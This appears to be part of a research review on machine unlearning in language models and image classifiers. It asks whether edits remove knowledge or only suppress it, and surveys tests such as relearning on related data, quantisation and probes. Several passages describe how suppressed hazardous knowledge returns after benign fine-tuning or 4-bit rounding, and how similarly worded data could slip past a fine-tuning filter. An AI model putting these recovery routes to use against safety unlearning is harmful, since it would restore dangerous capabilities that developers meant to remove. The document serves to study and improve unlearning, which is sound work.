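For the earlier model with only A and B, the retrained reference is trained on B alone. If training starts from zero weights, every gradient step moves them along B's input, so they end at (0.6, 0.8). The retrained model outputs 1 for B and 0.6 for A, even though it was never trained on A, because what it learned from B carries over to similar inputs.

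| How the weights arise | Weights | Answer to A | Answer to B | Distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training on A and B | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Push A to 0 | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Push A to 0 and protect B | (0, 1.25) | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Training on B alone (the reference) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

Both edits leave the model further from the reference than it was originally, and the edit that protects B leaves it furthest away. Yet that edit would look perfect on the usual test, because the model would get nothing right on the forget set and do as well as before on the retain set.

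The protected edit does pass through the reference weights, (0.6, 0.8), when A's answer has fallen to 0.6. To match the reference, the developer would have to stop there, but would have no retrained model to check that value against.

Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, suggest a way to find the stopping point for models with more weights than the data can determine. In such models the retain loss can't identify the reference, because the original model may already fit the retain data perfectly. They therefore define the target as the simplest model that fits the retain data, and search for it among changes that, to a first approximation, preserve the retained answers. If "simplest" means the shortest weight vector, this recovers (0.6, 0.8) exactly in the two-weight example. They prove exact or approximate guarantees for some classes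 of models, but in a transformer it is much harder to say which solution is simplest, or whether retraining would find it.

In some settings, gradient difference doesn't help no matter when it is stopped. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) analysed the method in logistic regression with correlated forget and retain examples. For some sizes of forget set, gradient difference moved the weights away from the retrained solution from the first step, so leaving the model unchanged would have been better.

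They also compared the predictions of 100 unlearned image classifiers with those of 100 retrained ones. Most settings either barely changed the model or broke it. For one forget set, containing 0.2% of the data, some runs got closer to the retrained models' predictions without breaking the model, but they took about a quarter of the computation needed for retraining.

Gradient ascent can work when examples overlap very little. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that for linear models and two-layer networks with high-dimensional data, one ascent step of the right size comes close to the solution that retraining on the retained data would give. Random high-dimensional inputs are nearly at right angles to each other, so undoing one example hardly affects the rest. Documents on related subjects are unlikely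 to be so well separated.

### The same example with a module

Suppose the developer had planned for A's removal by letting only B update the two shared weights during training. These weights become (0.6, 0.8) and output 0.6 for A. A separate module with weights (0.4, 0) learns the missing 0.4, so the combined output for A is $0.6 + 0.4 = 1$. Deleting the module leaves exactly (0.6, 0.8), the retrained reference, and nobody has to know in advance that the correct output for A after removal is 0.6.

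This relies on two conditions that are easy to meet in theory. The module must be active only on A, or it would add $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$ to the answer to B and make it 1.24. Training on A must also leave the shared weights unchanged, or part of what the model learned from A will remain after the developer deletes the module.

### What two weights leave out

With only two weights, the model can't give a different answer to A without changing one of the weights that store it. A deeper network can change its answer through a later weight instead. Suppose the two shared weights feed separate outputs for A and B, each with an output weight of 1. Setting A's output weight to 0 reduces A's output to 0, leaves B at 1 and doesn't change the shared weights (1, 0.5). Setting that weight back to 1 restores A completely.

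Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (*Hidden, Not Deleted*, 2026) studied this difference in a small network that compresses 16 features into four numbers, then reconstructs the features. They placed two of the features, also called A and B, in opposite directions on the same axis and compared ways to stop the network from outputting B. Their detection score was how often an input with B got a higher B output than an input without it, so 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.85 before any edit.

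Removing B's direction from the internal representation brought the score down to chance but more than doubled the error on A. Training the output stage to suppress B also brought the score down to chance, without changing the error on A. But B was still there, and restoring a single number in the output stage, B's bias, brought the score back to 0.82. Recovery was partial. At a threshold with about 1% false alarms, the restored network detected 36% of the inputs that contained B.

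This suggests that entanglement could encourage suppression as well as cause damage. A retain loss penalises removing a shared direction but not merely suppressing the forgotten output, so it favours suppression. Edits to larger models often follow this pattern. In classifiers, *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) found that unlearning mainly changed the final layer's weights and left the representations of the forgotten classes in place. In language models, *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) found that existing methods barely changed the weight vectors that encode a concept.

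But an edit can do more than suppress knowledge. Samanta and colleagues had kept the network's first stage fixed, which guaranteed that B's representation would survive. When they let that stage train at the same rate as the output stage, B's representation shrank to about a hundredth of its length, and restoring the bias no longer helped. Even training only the other 15 outputs could weaken B. More flexible detectors still found traces of B in the network's internal state. How much knowledge an edit removes rather than hides therefore depends partly on which weights the developer lets it change.

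### Testing whether entanglement causes damage

The two-weight example predicts that unlearning should damage retained knowledge less when that knowledge overlaps less with the forgotten knowledge. Earlier studies tested this indirectly by comparing forget sets or unlearning methods on the same model. Wybitul and colleagues kept the data and methods fixed and changed the model.

Researchers trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. The data contained about 3.7 billion tokens, 3.7% of them from biology articles. One model had ordinary training throughout. For the other five, the researchers used a form of gradient routing to separate biology from the rest by controlling which weights each article may update. They applied it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps, depending on the model.

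To check that this worked, they fed each model 1,024 passages and averaged its final-layer activations over each passage, which gave one point per passage. They then measured how far the biology points lay from the others. The separation grew with the share of gradient routing on all three statistics they used, and the largest jump came between 40% and 60%.

They then applied WGA, WDR and RMU to every model, with four to six settings per method and five runs per setting. To compare the models fairly at an equal amount of forgetting, they used the point where the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, which means the typical probability of the correct token had fallen by about a third. They measured the damage from unlearning by how much the loss on retained text had risen at that point.

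| Method | Cost in the most entangled model relative to the most disentangled ones | Complications |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times as high | None on retained text |
| WDR | about 1.3 times as high | The error ranges overlap |
| RMU | about 4 times as high | All costs are tiny, and the 20% model does about as well as the disentangled ones |

The WGA result is the most convincing. The models fall into two groups, the less separated (up to 40% gradient routing) and the more separated (60% and above), just as they did in the measurements of their activations. The same fourfold difference appeared on medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are close to biology and which none of the unlearning methods used as retain data. RMU showed no clear order among the models on these subjects, but its side effects were about a hundredth the size of WDR's, so small differences between models would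 be hard to see.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that changing the training procedure may have altered more than entanglement. Location is the obvious alternative explanation, because gradient routing also concentrates biology knowledge in a small part of the network, here one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each block. The unlearning methods had no information about this part, but their gradients could still have concentrated on it. The researchers also trained only one model at each level, and the five runs per setting repeated only the unlearning, so chance differences between training runs might explain exceptions such as the 20% model under RMU.

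Despite these problems, the experiment is good evidence that entanglement is one cause of collateral damage. It provides no evidence about residue, because Wybitul and colleagues measured the loss on biology and on other text immediately after unlearning and didn't test how fast the models relearned biology.

### Does it help to know where the knowledge sits?

If damage comes from changing shared weights, a natural remedy is to find the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge and change only those. Several unlearning methods do this. For example, *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) targets the layers where a model looks up facts.

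Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested whether locating the weights that store knowledge helps a model unlearn it. They used each of three existing ways of locating knowledge to select 10% of the outgoing weight vectors of a model's MLP units (the $v_j$ in the formula for an MLP layer). They then trained two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, to forget a tenth of the TOFU authors by changing only those vectors. In both models, a random 10% gave a better overall balance between forgetting and retention than any of the three selections.

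The three methods might have picked the wrong vectors. Lee and colleagues therefore built models in which they knew where the knowledge was. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set, then taught it the forget set by updating only a random 10% of the vectors. They tried to make the model forget by changing either those same vectors or a different random 10%. With WGA, NPO, RMU and a method based on preference optimisation, changing the same vectors had no detectable advantage. All p-values were above 0.3, but with five runs per condition, a small advantage could have gone unnoticed.

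Another experiment by Lee and colleagues helps explain this result. They trained each layer's MLP outputs to match those of the model that had never seen the forget set, and the wrong vectors could do this about as well as the right ones. Similarly, in the two-weight example, the developer could leave the module (0.4, 0) in place and add a second module (−0.4, 0) that also acts only on A. The model would give the same answers as after a deletion, but the first module would still contain everything it had learned, and removing the second would bring that knowledge back.

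If this is how the wrong vectors succeed, location should matter more for recovery than for the balance between forgetting and retention. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) looked at recovery. They taught models of 1 and 7 billion parameters personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They split the people into six groups, and each group's details could update only its own random 5% of the weights open to this training. Three groups served as the forget set and three as the retain set.

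A method's precision in targeting the right weights can be measured as the probability that a random weight from the forget groups' share scores higher for change than a random weight from elsewhere. Undirected change gives 0.5. On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, a version of NPO, was the most precise of the three existing methods but scored only 0.515. It still made the model forget almost as well as an "oracle" method that could change only the correct weights. The oracle scored 0.915, as expected, because it was given the correct weights in advance.

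Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models to answer questions about other people, prompted them repeatedly and counted how many of the 100 forgotten people had details that leaked. The oracle leaked the fewest people's email addresses. This supports the idea that editing the right weights leaves less to recover, but SimNPO was as resistant as the oracle on phone numbers and driver's licences, and another imprecise method leaked no phone numbers in the larger model.

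The oracle also used a different loss from the other methods, plain gradient difference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location. Lee and colleagues isolated it by using the same loss on both sets of vectors, but they didn't test recovery. The two papers' results are compatible, because an edit in the wrong place may balance forgetting and retention just as well and still leave more knowledge behind. Both experiments artificially put the knowledge in known weights, but an ordinary model may not keep a fact in any small set of weights.

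### Does entanglement predict which facts leak?

A third use of "entanglement" concerns connections among the facts the model is supposed to forget. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, asked whether well-connected facts are more likely to survive unlearning. Their framework, SKEB, measures connections in text, not in the model's weights. They built one network of names from the seven Harry Potter books, linking names that appear in the same chapters, and another from Wikipedia articles about US senators. A prompt scores higher if it mentions more names and if those names are close to central figures. A central figure's name contributes 1, a name one link away contributes 0.85, and a name two links away contributes about 0.72.

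They tested four models, with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters, on 1,200 prompts per subject. Before unlearning, the models answered high-scoring prompts correctly more often, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. Unlearning changed this in different ways:

- After training on generic replacement text, a method known as WHP because its developers introduced it in a paper called *Who's Harry Potter?*, the correlations were weaker but still positive, between 0.16 and 0.33.
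- After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, they were negative, between −0.14 and −0.25, in all eight combinations of model and subject.

Shah and colleagues argue that WHP hides the answers and leaves the underlying knowledge intact, while ascent damages the knowledge itself. Their explanation for the change of sign fits the two-weight example. If A and B both belong to the forget set, pushing A's answer to 0 lowers B's to 0.4 before the method has worked on B. A fact that overlaps with many other forgotten facts is damaged this way repeatedly. But the negative correlations are weak, and a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in recall.

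To test for causation, Shah and colleagues reworded prompts to raise or lower their scores without changing the question. After WHP, raising the score of low-scoring prompts increased correct answers from 11% to 69%, and lowering the score of high-scoring prompts reduced them from 74% to 12%. After ascent, raising low scores instead reduced correct answers from 13% to 4%, and lowering high scores increased them from 37% to 62%.

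These effects are large, but they don't show that entanglement in the weights caused them. Rewording a prompt changes the clues in it but leaves the fact and the model's weights the same. In one example, scores for different phrasings of a single Harry Potter question ranged from 1.37 to 71.2.

Some of the results are also hard to reconcile with the negative correlation. Before the rewording, ascent had left the high-scoring prompts with more correct answers than the low-scoring ones (37% against 13%), where a negative correlation would suggest fewer. Prompts that appealed to authority, such as a request from "a Hogwarts records official", had the highest average score of the four phrasings. After ascent, they still got 5 to 17 percentage points more correct answers than the direct questions in every model and on both subjects.

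SKEB may still help developers decide which questions to check first after unlearning. A classifier given the prompt's score and phrasing, the subject, the model's size and the unlearning method ranked a correctly answered prompt above an incorrectly answered one about 83% of the time, on questions it wasn't trained on. Developers could use these predictions without assuming that the score measures anything about how the model stores the facts.

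## What remains in the weights after unlearning?

A wrong answer doesn't show whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed, so researchers change the model slightly or look inside it, and check whether the forgotten answers come back. A recovered answer is evidence that the knowledge remained only if a model that never had it would have failed to give that answer, and the standard for establishing this differs between kinds of test.

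| Test | What the test adds | What to expect from a model that never had the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Training on related but separate facts | The format and the general subject | Scores near guessing, if the facts are really independent |
| Training on retained data only | Nothing from the forget set | Scores close to what it had before the test |
| Rounding the weights to fewer bits | No information at all | The same scores or slightly worse ones |
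| Reading the activations with a probe | The labels that train the probe | Only what general knowledge allows it to infer |

### How training on one fact can bring back another

A toy model shows why such tests can work. Suppose a model stores each of five facts as a number $m_i$ and multiplies it by a shared gate $g$, so its answer to fact $i$ is $g\,m_i$. The right answer is always 1, and before unlearning $g$ and all the $m_i$ equal 1. A developer could suppress the facts by lowering $g$ to 0.1, which reduces every answer to 0.1 but leaves the stored numbers unchanged. Or the developer could remove the facts by setting every $m_i$ to 0.

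Suppose we then train the model on four of the facts, using small gradient steps on the squared error. After suppression, training on each of the four facts increases the gate $g$, which at first rises 40 times as fast as any of the stored numbers. By the time the four answers are right, $g$ has reached 0.91, so the answer to the fifth fact is also 0.91, even though that fact was not in the training data. After removal, the same training rebuilds the four stored numbers, but the fifth stays at 0 because no training example involves it.

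The toy model also shows how the test can miss a fact that is still in the weights. If each fact had its own gate, training on four facts would leave the fifth gate closed, and the fifth fact would appear to be gone.

### Training on separate facts

Older relearning tests trained the model on the forgotten facts themselves, which could simply teach them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this by testing something like the fifth fact. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different. Formally, if $Y$ is the answer and $U(\theta)$ the unlearned weights, their mutual information (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) should be zero:

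$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0.$$

Nobody can compute how much of the unlearned information remains in a large model's weights, so researchers estimate it. They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another, unlearn all of them, and split them at random into a training set T and a held-out set V. They then train the unlearned model on T and test it on V. Since the facts in T carry almost no information about those in V, this training can't teach the model the answers to V and can only undo whatever was keeping it from giving them.

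Each dataset had five groups of 157 questions, four for training (T) and one for testing (V). One dataset asked for the years of twentieth-century events, another came from a general exam, and a third was a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. The main model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Deeb and Roger applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, at strengths that reduced accuracy on retained questions by at most 5%. After the unlearned models were trained on T, their accuracy on V recovered to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same training, for every method.

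The 88% figure overstates recovery a little because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, 88% of that would be about 70%. A model with no knowledge would score about 25% by guessing, which would count as about 31% recovery. Counting only the scores above 25%, the recovery would be 83%.

Two checks used invented people with random birth years. In the first, a model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% on V after training on T, so the training taught it next to nothing about the held-out people. The second used a model that certainly still contained the knowledge. It was taught the birth years, to 98% accuracy, by changing only the first half of its layers, and unlearning then changed only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birth years dropped to 35%, and training on T brought it back to 83%.

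For knowledge from pretraining, there is no comparison model that never learned the facts, since nobody trained a second Llama 3 without those historical dates. The conclusion that the knowledge stayed in the weights therefore depends on the facts being independent of each other. The approximate dates of the Second World War narrow down the date of a wartime conference, so the model could have inferred some of the recovered answers. But inference alone is unlikely to restore accuracy to near its original level on all three datasets.

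The results differed when the model had learned the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%, not far from guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. They tested only one such dataset. In benchmarks like TOFU, the model also learns the facts by fine-tuning, so a method that seems to erase them may do much worse on knowledge from pretraining.

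These figures describe the methods of 2024, and later results are more mixed. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) took a model unlearned with a variant of NPO and trained it on unrelated real-world facts, which raised its worst-case accuracy on the forgotten facts from 15% to 58%. A model unlearned with the paper's own method, JensUn, answered none of 20 questions on one topic, and training it on some of the forgotten facts recovered little beyond those facts. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) used Deeb and Roger's test. It compared methods that had nearly identical accuracy before the training on T, since a rise is hard to interpret when the starting points differ. After that training, its new method had lower accuracy on both datasets in the comparison.

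More recent results for RMU are no better. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a relearning test on 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1, and accuracy on hazardous biology and cybersecurity rose by 27 percentage points after RMU and by 30 after adaptive RMU. Some other versions recovered little, but only because unlearning had wrecked the model's general behaviour, so low recovery is a good sign only if the model still works.

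### Training on retained data only

A stricter test uses no forgotten material. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, ran it on image classifiers, which are small enough to make training the retrained reference feasible. Their main dataset, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The forget set was 500 of the 5,000 airplane images.

The test used the 500 airplanes that were hardest to recognise from other examples. Typical airplanes would have made it uninformative, because a model that never saw them still labels nearly all of them correctly. The retrained model labelled just under half of the atypical ones correctly, so a higher score would have to come from something other than general knowledge of airplanes.

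Several unlearning methods, including SCRUB and circuit breakers, lowered the score to about the same level. SCRUB trains the model to diverge from its original predictions on the forget set and match them elsewhere, while circuit breakers change internal activations much as RMU does. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained each model further on the retained images alone. The unlearned models' accuracy on the forgotten airplanes rose from around 50% to nearly 100%, while the retrained model's accuracy barely changed.

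This is hard to explain unless the weights still store knowledge from before unlearning. A model can't learn to recognise these particular airplanes from the retained images, or the retrained model would have learned to as well.

The retrained model is needed as a reference because relearning can also teach a model something new. When the researchers added 10 or 100 of the forgotten airplanes to the training data, the retrained model also improved somewhat on the others, so part of any recovery in this setting is new learning about odd-looking airplanes. They repeated the test with 500 atypical images from all ten classes, where learning one image helps little with another. The retrained model's accuracy on the held-out images remained very low even with 100 relearning examples, but many unlearned models again came close to 100%.

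The effect was somewhat weaker when the researchers replaced the retained images with test images the model had never trained on. Data the model has already trained on seem particularly effective at moving the weights back towards their old state.

Membership inference, a common privacy check, detected none of this. It uses a model's loss to predict whether an image was in the training data, and 50% accuracy is no better than chance. The simple version that Siddiqui and colleagues used was 51.6% accurate on the SCRUB model and 52.2% on the retrained one. By that measure SCRUB had succeeded, though its forgotten images came back almost completely. A more sophisticated membership test might have detected this.

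### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between the weights before and after unlearning, $\lVert \theta' - \theta_0 \rVert_2$. The methods that failed had hardly changed the weights, and methods that moved them further generally resisted recovery better.

They also looked at linear mode connectivity, which describes what happens on the straight line between two models:

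$$\theta(a) = (1-a)\,\theta_0 + a\,\theta', \qquad 0 \le a \le 1.$$

The two models are linearly connected if accuracy stays high for every $a$, and separated by a barrier if it collapses somewhere in between. There was a barrier between the original model and the retrained reference, even though both had started training from the same initial weights. There was none between the original model and the one that SCRUB produced. One can picture the SCRUB model on the slope of the original model's loss valley, where ordinary training on retained data carries it back down.

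Three methods deliberately push the model's weights away from their original values. WDR rewards distance directly. Weight distortion adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model by training on retained data. Connectivity-based fine-tuning tries to create a barrier between the old and new models by raising the loss at their midpoint. On CIFAR-10, WDR and weight distortion resisted recovery far better than earlier methods. Connectivity-based fine-tuning created a higher barrier than other methods, but it moved the weights relatively little and resisted recovery less well, so distance predicted resistance better than barrier height did.

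WDR's record outside that setting is uneven. On a larger classifier, with the settings carried over unchanged, it became vulnerable to relearning. The results on Imagenette, a set of higher-resolution photographs, are also less flattering than the CIFAR-10 ones:

| Accuracy on the forget set | After unlearning | After further training on retained images |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 67.5% | 63.5% |
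| SCRUB | 85.7% | 93.4% |
| Weight distortion | 74.0% | 78.9% |
| WDR | 84.4% | 73.9% |

WDR had barely made the model forget, since its score started 17 points above the reference. Further training lowered the score to 10 points above. Judging by the final scores, WDR left less to recover than SCRUB but more than retraining, although the change in score alone would suggest that it left nothing.

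The methods that most resisted recovery on CIFAR-10 also had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images. A more damaged model has also moved further in weight space, so it is hard to tell whether the distance or the general damage protects against recovery. But WDR and weight distortion change the distance directly, which is better evidence than a correlation across methods.

Unlearning also saved little time over retraining in the main experiments, taking about 2.5 hours when the original training took about 3. Weight distortion took much less time. After a single pass over the data, the model classified 43.5% of the forgotten airplanes correctly, and 61% after further training on retained images. The 61% is above the reference but far below the near-complete recovery with SCRUB.

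### Lower numerical precision

Companies often quantise a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Quantisation involves no new data or learning, so any knowledge that appears afterwards must already have been in the weights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that proposed NPO, found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantisation alone can reverse unlearning.

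Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size. With $N$ bits, the step is

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

If the largest weight in a group is 0.8, the rounding step is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.33. At 4 bits both values round to 0.3, which erases the edit. At 8 bits 0.32 rounds to about 0.319 and 0.33 to about 0.331, so the edit remains. A weight close to a rounding boundary can round differently after a tiny change, but few weights are that close. If unlearning changed every weight by 0.001 and the weights were evenly spread, about 1% would round differently at 4 bits and 16% at 8 bits.

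Developers keep the weight changes in unlearning small to protect the rest of the model, using low learning rates and retain terms in the loss. Three popular benchmarks use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Because the changes are so small, coarsely rounding the unlearned model's weights produces a model close to a rounded copy of the original.

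Zhang and colleagues tested this on news articles and on the Harry Potter novels. For the novels, one measure was how closely a model continued passages from the books, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO with a KL penalty | 12.4 | 70.9 |
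| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 17.9 |

Before rounding, the two models with a KL penalty looked slightly better than the reference. Rounding to 4 bits restored most of the text in those two models but not in the reference. Across all the methods that protected retained knowledge, the average share of targeted knowledge still present rose from 21% before rounding to 83% after. The 83% appears to be measured against the original model at 4 bits, which itself lost something in rounding. In the table, for example, 75.6 is 89% of 85.3. At 8 bits the scores hardly changed from full precision, as the explanation predicts.

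Gradient ascent without a retain term scored 0 before and after rounding, but it also scored 0 on the retained material because it had made the model useless.

If rounding doesn't bring knowledge back, that is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Siddiqui and colleagues rounded their image classifiers too, and accuracy on the forgotten images stayed level until the models broke down at around 8 bits. Yet a short run of training on retained images almost completely restored accuracy on the forgotten ones. They suggest that larger models are more vulnerable to rounding because unlearning changes each of their weights less. The JensUn model from *Unlearning That Lasts* also stayed at zero at 8 and 4 bits, which shows only that its edit was large enough to survive rounding.

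### Probes of internal activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to read an answer from a model's activations. Because it leaves the model unchanged, it might seem the most direct test of what remains after unlearning.

A successful probe can show that information reaches the activations even though it never reaches the output, as in the small network of Samanta and colleagues. But a probe can also succeed because of what it learned from its own training labels, or because the model's general knowledge makes some answers easy to infer. As with fine-tuning, the probe should be tested on facts that are independent of its training examples, and a retrained model should get the same probe. The retrained model must not have learned the material in pretraining, unlike those in *Suppression or Deletion*, which had.

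A failed probe is even weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. In the toy model with a gate, setting $g$ to 0 makes the activation $g\,m_i$ equal to 0 for every fact, so no probe of that activation could recover the stored numbers, though they are still in the weights. Deeb and Roger point out that linear probes also get low accuracy on real models unlearned with RMU, even though people can still extract the knowledge with carefully written prompts.

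Measuring how far the internals have changed doesn't help much, either. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* found that, across its 11 models, a larger change in the internal structure related to the forgotten subject went with more recovery later (a rank correlation of 0.65). Models that unlearning had barely altered had little to recover, while RMU caused a large, specific change that training could undo. A large internal change on the right subject is therefore what one would expect when unlearning has successfully suppressed the knowledge.

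### What triggers the recovery?

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), Hu, Fu and colleagues showed that further training on harmless, loosely related text can restore forgotten knowledge, an effect now known as benign relearning. Training on public medical articles brought back answers about dangerous biology, and training on general encyclopedia text about Harry Potter brought back word-for-word passages from the novels. They conclude that existing methods merely suppress a model's output.

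*BLUR* (2025), a benchmark with relearning data at several levels of relevance, found that recovery was stronger when the data overlapped more with the forgotten material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, dispute that the overlap explains this. The datasets differed in size, so a fixed number of passes gave some models more training steps than others. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps and compared the best scores reached during training, most of the advantage of the more relevant data disappeared. On Harry Potter questions, meaningless Latin filler text worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

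Yoon and colleagues think similar wording matters more for relearning than shared subject matter, and tested this on TOFU. The model had to forget ten invented authors, and the test asked for their full names, given a birthplace and date of birth. One relearning set asked other questions about the same authors. The other asked for full names in almost the same words, but about authors the model was supposed to remember. Yoon and colleagues score similarity by how many single-character edits turn one sentence into another, with 1 for identical sentences. The questions about other authors scored 0.45 against the test questions, and those about the same authors scored 0.23.

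The similarly worded questions restored more of the forgotten names than questions about the forgotten authors did, under all three methods tested (gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB). After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the similarly worded questions brought names back within a few updates, while the questions about the forgotten authors brought back none. This is striking because, in the published example, the text about the same author contains the author's full name.

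This seems to happen because unlearning acts on the wrong part of the answer. Nearly all the answers begin with a stock phrase like "The full name of the author is", and during unlearning the loss rose more on this phrase than on the name. The phrase thus worked much like the shared gate in the toy model, and training on it with other authors opened the gate for every author.

If so, a more varied forget set should help. They had GPT-4o reword the questions and repeated the unlearning. The losses on stock words and names now rose about equally, and after 50 steps of unlearning no names came back. The model also kept more of its general ability, though its average score on the retained authors was still only 0.31, up from 0.16.

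The TOFU experiment is persuasive evidence for the wording explanation, but the reanalysis of BLUR supports it less well. On the Harry Potter data, the similarity scores of the three relearning sets range only from 0.177 to 0.189, too narrow a range to explain much. On hazardous knowledge, the relearning sets rank in the same order by similarity of wording as by relevance, so the two effects can't be separated. Knowledge can also be recovered without copying the wording of the forget set. Deeb and Roger used plain sentences for unlearning and then trained on multiple-choice questions, and most of the knowledge came back.

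The finding matters for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because a filter that rejects data on the forbidden subject would still let through harmless questions that have the right form.

### Old knowledge, new learning or inference?

Neither side of that dispute denies that something comes back, but some of it may never have been in the weights. Medical articles contain real biology, and a capable model can combine what it has just read with knowledge it was meant to keep. Siddiqui and colleagues give this as a reason for working with image classifiers, where it is clearer what the model should no longer know. The word-for-word passages from Harry Potter are better evidence than the biology answers that something remained in the weights, because an encyclopedia article doesn't contain the novel's sentences.

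Researchers can measure what remains in the weights by giving the unlearned model and a retrained control the same treatment and comparing the results. Whatever the control gains comes from new learning or inference, so anything the unlearned model has beyond that is residue.

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, compared how fast unlearned image generators and a reference model learned the forgotten category. They trained each model for 50 steps on 20 images of that category and counted how often it then generated such images. Their score divides the unlearned model's change by the reference's, so a score of 1 means that both learned equally fast. On photographs of faces, where the forgotten category was men, every unlearned model scored between 1.33 and 1.53. Because the reference model had the same training, the 20 photographs alone don't explain the extra speed, which points to knowledge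 that remained after unlearning.

On handwritten digits, models that had unlearned the digit 1 scored between 0 and 0.32. Mandal and Gottwald take this as a sign of successful unlearning. But a model that relearns a digit three times as slowly as one that never saw it still differs from that reference, and the edit may have left something that obstructs learning. Plain gradient ascent scored 0, but it had ruined the generated images altogether. Each score comes from a single run with 128 generated images per measurement, so small differences between methods mean little.

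By this standard, the clearest cases of stored knowledge are the CIFAR-10 airplanes and the Harry Potter passages that reappeared after quantization to 4 bits. In both cases, the same treatment had no such effect on the retrained reference model. The invented authors' names are nearly as clear, since a full invented name would be very hard to guess from questions about other people. Deeb and Roger's results on pretrained facts probably show stored knowledge too, but that conclusion depends on how independent the facts are.

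Other results show only that the unlearned behaviour is fragile. If accuracy on biology questions rises after training on medical text, and no reference model had the same training, the rise might come from old knowledge, new learning or both. Fast relearning is also ambiguous if nobody knows how quickly a fresh model would learn the same material.

The cases with a proper control involve small image models, or language models that learned the material by fine-tuning. If a language model learned a subject in pretraining, the control is a second model pretrained without that subject, which is too expensive for most unlearning studies. The experiments that compare weight edits with removable modules do include such a control.

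## Can a better weight edit remove the remains?

A weight edit can, in principle, remove knowledge completely. The retrained reference has the same architecture as the original model, so the difference between their weights, $\theta_R - \theta_0$, is an edit that leaves no residue, but the developer can't compute it without retraining. Most of the edits that left knowledge behind were small and were trained with losses that a model can satisfy by suppressing knowledge instead of removing it. The residue may therefore be a fault of those methods, and researchers have proposed several ways to correct it.

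In the toy model, five facts share a gate $g$, and the answer to fact $i$ is $g\,m_i$, where $m_i$ is a stored number. Suppression closes the gate, while removal sets the stored numbers to zero.

### Editing where the model looks facts up

One remedy is to change the stored numbers and leave the gate alone. *Mechanistic Unlearning* tries this in three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Earlier interpretability work suggests that such models recall a fact in two stages. When a model processes an athlete's name, certain MLP layers add information about the athlete, including their sport, to the residual stream. Later components pick out the sport and turn it into an answer.

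Common methods of locating knowledge, such as causal tracing, swap a component's activations between a normal and a corrupted input and measure how much the final answer changes. These methods tend to select later components, which shape the output. To find the look-up layers instead, the researchers trained a probe at every layer to read the athlete's sport, and chose the layers where probe accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned only those layers so that the model gave a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes but still answered correctly for the others. For comparison, they edited an equal number of weights, chosen by causal tracing.

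Following Deeb and Roger's method, the model was retrained on half of the forgotten athletes and tested on the other half. Retraining recovered about 20% of the forgotten information after the look-up edit and up to 63% after edits located by causal tracing. Probes also recovered the least information after the look-up edit. After the output-based edits, a probe trained on other athletes could still identify the old sport of nearly all the forgotten ones from the early layers.

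This agrees with the *LACUNA* results, in which location mattered more for recovery than for the balance between forgetting and retention. But the relearning test was informative on only one of the tasks. When the edit covered every basketball player, retraining on half of them taught the model to answer "basketball" for the rest. On CounterFact, which has more varied facts, retraining recovered nothing after any of the edits, so the test couldn't distinguish between them. The comparison was also between ways of choosing weights and included no retrained model. The evidence comes from the method's developers.

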